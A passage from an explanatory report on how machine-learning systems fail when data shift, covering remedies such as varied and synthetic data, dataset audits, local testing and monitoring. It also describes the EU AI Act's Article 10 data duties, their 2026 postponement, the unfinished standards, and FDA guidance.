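The best method gained eight points on the motors, so Dong and colleagues' description of the gains as marginal is too harsh there. But nobody could have picked the best method in advance, because the one that did best in the kitchens came last on the motors, behind ordinary training. In every row, data from the new place added between 6 and 22 points beyond the best method.

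*The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) offers one reason why a method might succeed on one dataset and fail on another. Many methods penalise a system for reacting to certain changes in its inputs, such as a change of colour. In a simple linear model, a penalty of strength λ reduces the system's reaction to a change from 1 to 1/(1 + 2λμ), where μ measures how much the penalty covers that kind of change. If μ is 1, a strength of 10 reduces the reaction to about 5%. If μ is 0, the penalty has no effect at any strength. A developer who penalises reactions to colour therefore gains nothing if the camera angle changes instead. Penalising every kind of change equally avoids this problem but also weakens the system's reaction to differences that matter. Rajput proved the result only for linear models.

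### Larger and more varied data

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues found it much more robust than a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet's own test photographs, but on sketches of the same objects CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard network 25.2%.

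CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, any of which might have made it more robust. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested five: the amount of data, its source, the use of text in training, the use of text in testing, and the training objective. To separate the effect of the text from that of the images, they recovered the original Flickr captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures and trained a CLIP-style model on them. This model was no more robust than an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. They concluded that the more varied images were the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

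The internet is full of sketches, so CLIP's training data probably contained many, and this result does not show that CLIP can handle kinds of image it has never seen. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) filtered a huge web collection to leave only natural photographs, trained CLIP models on them and tested the models on drawings and other artwork. Much of CLIP's usual advantage disappeared. Variety seems to help mainly by covering more of the conditions that a system will meet. Targeted collection has the same benefit, but someone has to predict those conditions.

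Increasing the amount of data is less reliable on its own. Adding a large source can make a system worse, as happened with the skin images, and even a large web collection will contain little Tagalog if few people write it online.

### Synthetic data

A developer who cannot find enough real cases can generate artificial ones, with a simulator or with a model trained on real examples. Ktena and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained image generators on tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They used these generators to add artificial images of rare conditions and small groups to the training data. This improved accuracy for those groups, especially on images from other hospitals and clinics.

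An image generator can combine features it has seen separately, such as a rare disease in one group of patients and a skin tone common in another. This may be enough to break an accidental link between the disease and skin tone. But the generator has no information about how the disease looks on that skin, so it may produce plausible pictures that are wrong. Testing on artificial images would not reveal the error, because those images would contain it too. The system therefore needs to be tested on real cases, even if it can be trained on artificial ones.

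Training repeatedly on generated data can also remove rare cases. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that when each model learns only from the output of the previous one, rare cases disappear first. Random resampling has the same effect. If one item in a collection of 100 is rare and someone draws a new collection of 100 at random, with repeats, there is a 37% chance that the new collection lacks the rare item, in which case every later copy will lack it too.

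Developers can avoid most of the harm from training on synthetic data by keeping the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models did not collapse when each generation trained on the original data together with the accumulated synthetic data. Synthetic data is safest when it supplements real data and covers conditions the developer understands well enough to simulate. In CoinRun, for example, the developer can program the game to place the coin anywhere.

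### Inspecting data before training

Many of these remedies require someone to know what is wrong with the data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues (2018) proposed that the makers of every dataset answer a standard set of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses to avoid. If the dataset is a sample, its makers would also state what larger set it comes from, whether it represents that set, and how they checked.

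There is some evidence that datasheets change what engineers notice. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021), 23 people thought aloud while using a dataset with deliberate ethical problems. The 11 who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. The study was small and recorded what people said, but did not measure whether their systems improved. A datasheet also cannot include problems that its writers never noticed.

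In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) developed a method that ranks a dataset's recorded attributes, such as the hospital or the presence of a ruler in a photograph, by how likely a system is to misuse them. An attribute poses a risk if it helps to predict the right answer (utility) and a network can recognise it in the image (detectability).

An attribute's utility is its mutual information with the answer, or how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cancer, and dermatologists placed a ruler beside 60% of the cancers and 20% of the harmless lesions. For someone who knows nothing else about a photograph, the uncertainty about the diagnosis is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. The chance of cancer is 75% with a ruler and 33% without one. Knowing only whether there is a ruler reduces the average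 uncertainty to 0.88 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.12 bits.

To measure detectability, Pavlak and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute from the image. But when they assigned an imaginary attribute to skin photographs at random, though more often to cancers, networks predicted it far better than chance by recognising the cancers. They therefore measure how well the network's predictions match the attribute among images with the same diagnosis. By this measure, the imaginary attribute scored practically zero, while visible changes to the images still scored highly.

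They checked the method by adding artificial marks to the photographs and training networks to recognise cancer. The more closely a mark was correlated with cancer (its utility), the worse the networks performed when the correlation was reversed. Among marks with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally reduced performance more. Of 36 combinations of mark and utility, the method flagged 32 as visible, and the four it missed had almost no effect on the networks.

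In HAM10000, a popular collection of skin photographs from two sites, the method ranked the source of the picture as the greatest risk, followed by skin tone, rulers and purple ink marks. Others had already drawn attention to rulers, but Pavlak and colleagues believed they were the first to report the risk from the source. Drenkow and colleagues extended the method in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2026). Their version, G-AUDIT, works on written patient records and tables of intensive-care data as well as images.

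The ranking shows which cues to check but does not prove that a system relies on them. It also does not distinguish misleading links from real ones. Light skin, for example, does carry a higher risk of melanoma, and Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and the position of the lesion out of their ranking because these matter medically. Finally, the method covers only recorded attributes. In the pedestrian example, it could have flagged darkness only if the time of day had been recorded for each image.

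### Limiting use and declining to answer

If the data cannot be fixed, an operator can avoid using the system in conditions it handles badly. The city could switch off its pedestrian detector at night, for example. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. After years of failed attempts to fix the fault, Google disabled the recognition of primates, which prevented the offensive labels without correcting their cause. Biderman and colleagues point out that the app still cannot recognise a gorilla more than a decade later.

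That restriction had little downside for users. Limiting a diagnostic program to the groups in its training data would be safer than using it on everyone, but the other groups would not get its benefits.

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. This usually improves average accuracy on the remaining cases, but Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can widen performance gaps and even lower accuracy for some groups. A network that relies on the background may confidently mistake a waterbird for a landbird. It then gives the wrong answer there while declining less certain cases, some of which it would have got right. When Jones and colleagues used networks from worst-group training, which had similar accuracy across groups before declining any cases, declining improved accuracy for every group.

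Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Byrd and Lipton gave their cat-and-dog networks images of random noise, and the networks almost always agreed in labelling them as cats, so agreement between several networks doesn't prove that an input resembles their training data. Declining to classify an input also has drawbacks, as it did for patients in the Thai clinics.

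### Testing locally and monitoring afterwards

A local test measures the error directly if the test cases match local use. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing the test set with the target population on recorded features such as age, diagnosis and type of scanner. It also advises checking for accidental links between features in the set. A link between age and diagnosis may be real, but if most of the older patients' slides came from one scanner, errors caused by a fault in that scanner could be wrongly attributed to the patients' age.

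The evidence for testing on outside data is strong. Across 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients, *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* found that the usual tests overestimated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average. The study also predicted accuracy on outside data without using any, by estimating how much a model relied on cues left by the way each hospital collected its records. These predictions were within 4% of the measured accuracy on average. They could help a developer reject a poor model early, but they cannot account for a condition that is absent from all the developer's data, so a hospital still has reason to run its own test.

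A local test goes out of date as patients, equipment and streets change. Monitoring accuracy requires correct answers, which may arrive months later or never, so operators can also monitor the inputs. If the share of night images rises from 10% to 50%, a sample of 100 unlabelled images will show it, whereas measuring the extra errors would require people to label the images.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of monitoring on chest X-rays from before and during the arrival of COVID-19. Monitoring accuracy alone detected the change in patients poorly. Methods that compared the images themselves depended heavily on the number of images, so a small hospital may notice a change late. Monitoring inputs can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a new typeface on the scans, and it will miss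 a change in the correct labels. If doctors redefine a disease, the images will look the same, and only newly labelled cases will show that the system is now wrong.

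## What law and safety engineering require of training data

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to inspect their data, test a system on small groups or monitor it after launch. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will make some of these steps compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 sets out the duties on data.

### Which systems Article 10 binds

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law regulates and that needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may fall within one of eight areas listed in National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A program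 that rates job candidates is likely to be high-risk, but wide use alone does not make a general-purpose chatbot high-risk.

The Act covers a pedestrian detector in a car only indirectly. It leaves cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery to their own safety laws, which are supposed to adopt matching requirements.

### The clauses

The table summarises the European Commission's *Article 10* and gives an example for each clause. "Validation" data here means data used to tune a system, not the external validation described earlier.

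| Paragraph | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use training, validation and testing data that meet the criteria below | An X-ray program |
| 2(a)–(c) | Manage design choices, collection, labelling and cleaning properly, including where the data came from | Software that extracts labels from doctors' reports |
| 2(d) | State assumptions about what the data measure and represent | Health-care costs used as a measure of illness |
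| 2(e), (h) | Assess whether there is enough suitable data, and how to deal with gaps | No photographs taken at night |
| 2(f), (g) | Look for biases that could harm health, safety or rights, and act on them, especially where outputs affect later inputs | Crime records that send police back to the same streets |
| 3 | Use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people concerned | Too few X-rays of children |
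| 4 | Allow for the places, contexts, behaviour and functions involved in the intended use | A pneumonia detector moved to a new hospital |
| 6 | If the system involves no training, apply these rules to the testing data only | A scoring formula written by hand |

The 2026 amendments moved paragraph 5 elsewhere. Paragraph 3 also lets a developer meet its criteria by combining datasets, so a collection of daytime photographs is acceptable if another collection covers the night. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, labels should also be relevant and sufficiently representative.

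The Commission's web page summarises the article as requiring data to be "representative, and free of errors". This summary, which has no legal force, is stricter than the law because it omits the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible".

"Sufficiently representative" in view of an intended purpose is closest to "good enough for a purpose" among Kruskal and Mosteller's nine meanings. Paragraph 4 is closer to coverage, because it concerns particular settings and not their proportions. "Appropriate statistical properties" could mean either coverage or a miniature.

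Article 10 lets developers choose what their mix of training data should achieve. The hospital could choose a mix of X-rays that matches its patients, minimises the overall error, or gives children and adults the same error rate, and it could probably defend any of these choices. The developer also writes the statement of intended purpose, so a company that sells its program only for adults needs no X-rays of children, although children then get no benefit from it.

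### The delay

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, postponed them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in the eight areas, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and its maker can keep selling identical units. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage improvements, because authorities might treat retraining an old system on better data as a significant change and apply the full requirements.

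According to the amending law, the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the change was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. SME United, which represents small businesses, argued that its members needed standards and official guidance before the rules applied.

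The European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay, and other campaigners disputed the need for it. The EU's data protection authorities accepted there were objective reasons for it but worried about its effect on fundamental rights, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion On Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026).

The argument about missing standards is stronger for some clauses than for others. Without a standard or a court ruling, a company cannot be sure how much data is "sufficiently representative", but it can still record where its data came from, state its assumptions and count errors by group.

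The Commission had proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, with the dates above as the latest possible. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. Companies must therefore comply in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

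### Sensitive data

To find out whether a system makes more errors on an ethnic minority, a tester has to know who belongs to that minority. EU data protection law restricts the use of a special category of data, which includes ethnicity, health, religion and political opinions but not sex or age.

The original Article 10 let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a keeps this permission and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only when this is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also secure the data, record why they needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them when the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

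The Commission had proposed a weaker necessity test, which Parliament and the Council tightened. The data protection authorities also wanted to limit the exception to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI*. For the newly included organisations, the final text requires the bias to be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to create a risk of illegal discrimination. BEUC objected to the wider use of sensitive data, while CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, welcomed it.

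The safeguards protect people's privacy but make repeated testing harder. A company that deletes its ethnicity data after correcting a bias may need to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned. The ban on access by other parties also seems to prevent it from handing the data to an independent auditor. Article 4a does not require the newly included organisations to look for bias.

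### The unfinished standards

A technical standard could turn "sufficiently representative" into something a company can measure. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one such standard had been published. It covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption applies to the article on that subject, Article 17, not to Article 10.

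The most important standard here, prEN 18284, was still in development. It is meant to define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. James Davenport, who leads the group writing it, presented an outline in June 2025 that also covered labels, maintenance and the independence of test data. He asked for help with the measures of bias in a companion standard (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). His group was not trying to standardise the exception for sensitive data, partly because nobody knew how to standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary".

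A separate report from ETSI, another European standards body, shows how difficult the metrics are to interpret. It defines 18 measures of data quality and tries them on the US census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than that, which the report treats as a warning sign of bias, according to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (2026). But if men in the population were that much more likely to be high earners, a perfectly representative sample would show the same gap. The measure can therefore identify a difference that deserves attention, but it can't show whether the sample caused that difference.

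### Defined operating conditions

Safety engineers in aviation and the car industry first define the conditions in which a system will operate, called its *operational design domain*. For a pedestrian detector, they might list the permitted range of light, weather, road types, and the pedestrian's distance and posture. They then argue in writing, with evidence, that the data cover this domain and that the system is safe enough within it. They also plan what the vehicle should do if it leaves the domain, such as slowing down or stopping.

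Five kinds of light, five of weather, four of road, six postures and three distances give 1,800 combinations, and ten more yes-or-no conditions raise that to 1.8 million. Instead of covering every combination, engineers can make sure that every pair of conditions occurs in the data. The original five attributes have only 209 pairs, and each photograph covers ten of them. A fault that appears only when three conditions coincide could still go unnoticed.

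The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes complete data from representative data in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). Data are complete if they sufficiently cover the operational design domain, and representative if their key characteristics are distributed as they will be in use. Completeness is what this report calls coverage, and representativeness is close to what it calls a miniature. The guidance is clearer than Article 10 of the AI Act, which uses both terms without defining them. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes several kinds of aviation rules.

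*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by a working group convened by a research institute in Toulouse, points out that nobody can show that a dataset is representative without knowing the distribution of the population. An engineer can compare the share of night images with the share of driving done at night, but has no such figure for everything else that might vary in a street photograph.

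Neyman's work suggests one way around this, because random sampling gives valid estimates for any population. If a city photographs its streets at random times and places, and the detector makes no errors on 3,000 independent images, the city can be 95% confident that the detector's error rate on those streets is below 0.1%. But such a test evaluates the finished system and does not show that its training data were representative. It also requires access to the operating environment, which the maker of a new aircraft may not have before certification.

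A defined domain also depends on the engineers' assumptions, which can be wrong. Uber's software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A dataset could have covered every condition on a list with the same omission and still left out the situation in which the Tempe crash happened.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no direct equivalent of Article 10. It requires evidence that a device is safe and effective or, for many devices, that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and it explains in guidance what evidence it expects. In 2021 it published principles for machine learning with the British and Canadian regulators. Under these principles, the clinical study and both the training and test data should sufficiently represent the relevant characteristics of the intended patients, in samples of adequate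 size.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that device makers describe where their data came from, how they produced the labels and how well the data reflect the intended patients and conditions of use. It also recommends that they keep test data separate from development data, report performance for relevant groups and tell users about known limitations. These recommendations are not binding, so a maker can offer other evidence.

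A maker can also ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The plan must describe the changes, the data and tests the maker will use, and the risks. An approved plan lets the maker retrain a program on data from new kinds of patients without another application, if the changes stay within the plan.

### Whether an outsider could check

The public will not be able to check compliance with Article 10 directly, because companies write the required technical documentation for the authorities and for any outside body that assesses the product. For stand-alone systems, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric ones, and the makers of the others assess their own systems.

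Authorities can demand training datasets. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can also enter company premises and copy data. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the market surveillance authorities. A rejected job applicant can complain to an authority but has no general right to see the training data.

An inspector would need more than the full dataset to judge whether it is adequate. The inspector could count the X-rays of children and have doctors check a sample of the labels, but deciding whether there are enough of these X-rays would also require knowing which patients the program will serve and how much more examples would reduce its errors.

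In the United States, FDA reviewers can ask for details that makers often leave unpublished, such as the demographic make-up of the training data.

Outsiders can still test a product they have access to, as the auditors of face recognition did. A large performance gap would give an authority good reason to investigate, but it would not prove a breach of Article 10, because something other than the training data might have caused it. A hospital has more leverage than a patient or a journalist, since it can refuse to buy a program until the maker describes the training data and allows a trial on the hospital's own cases.
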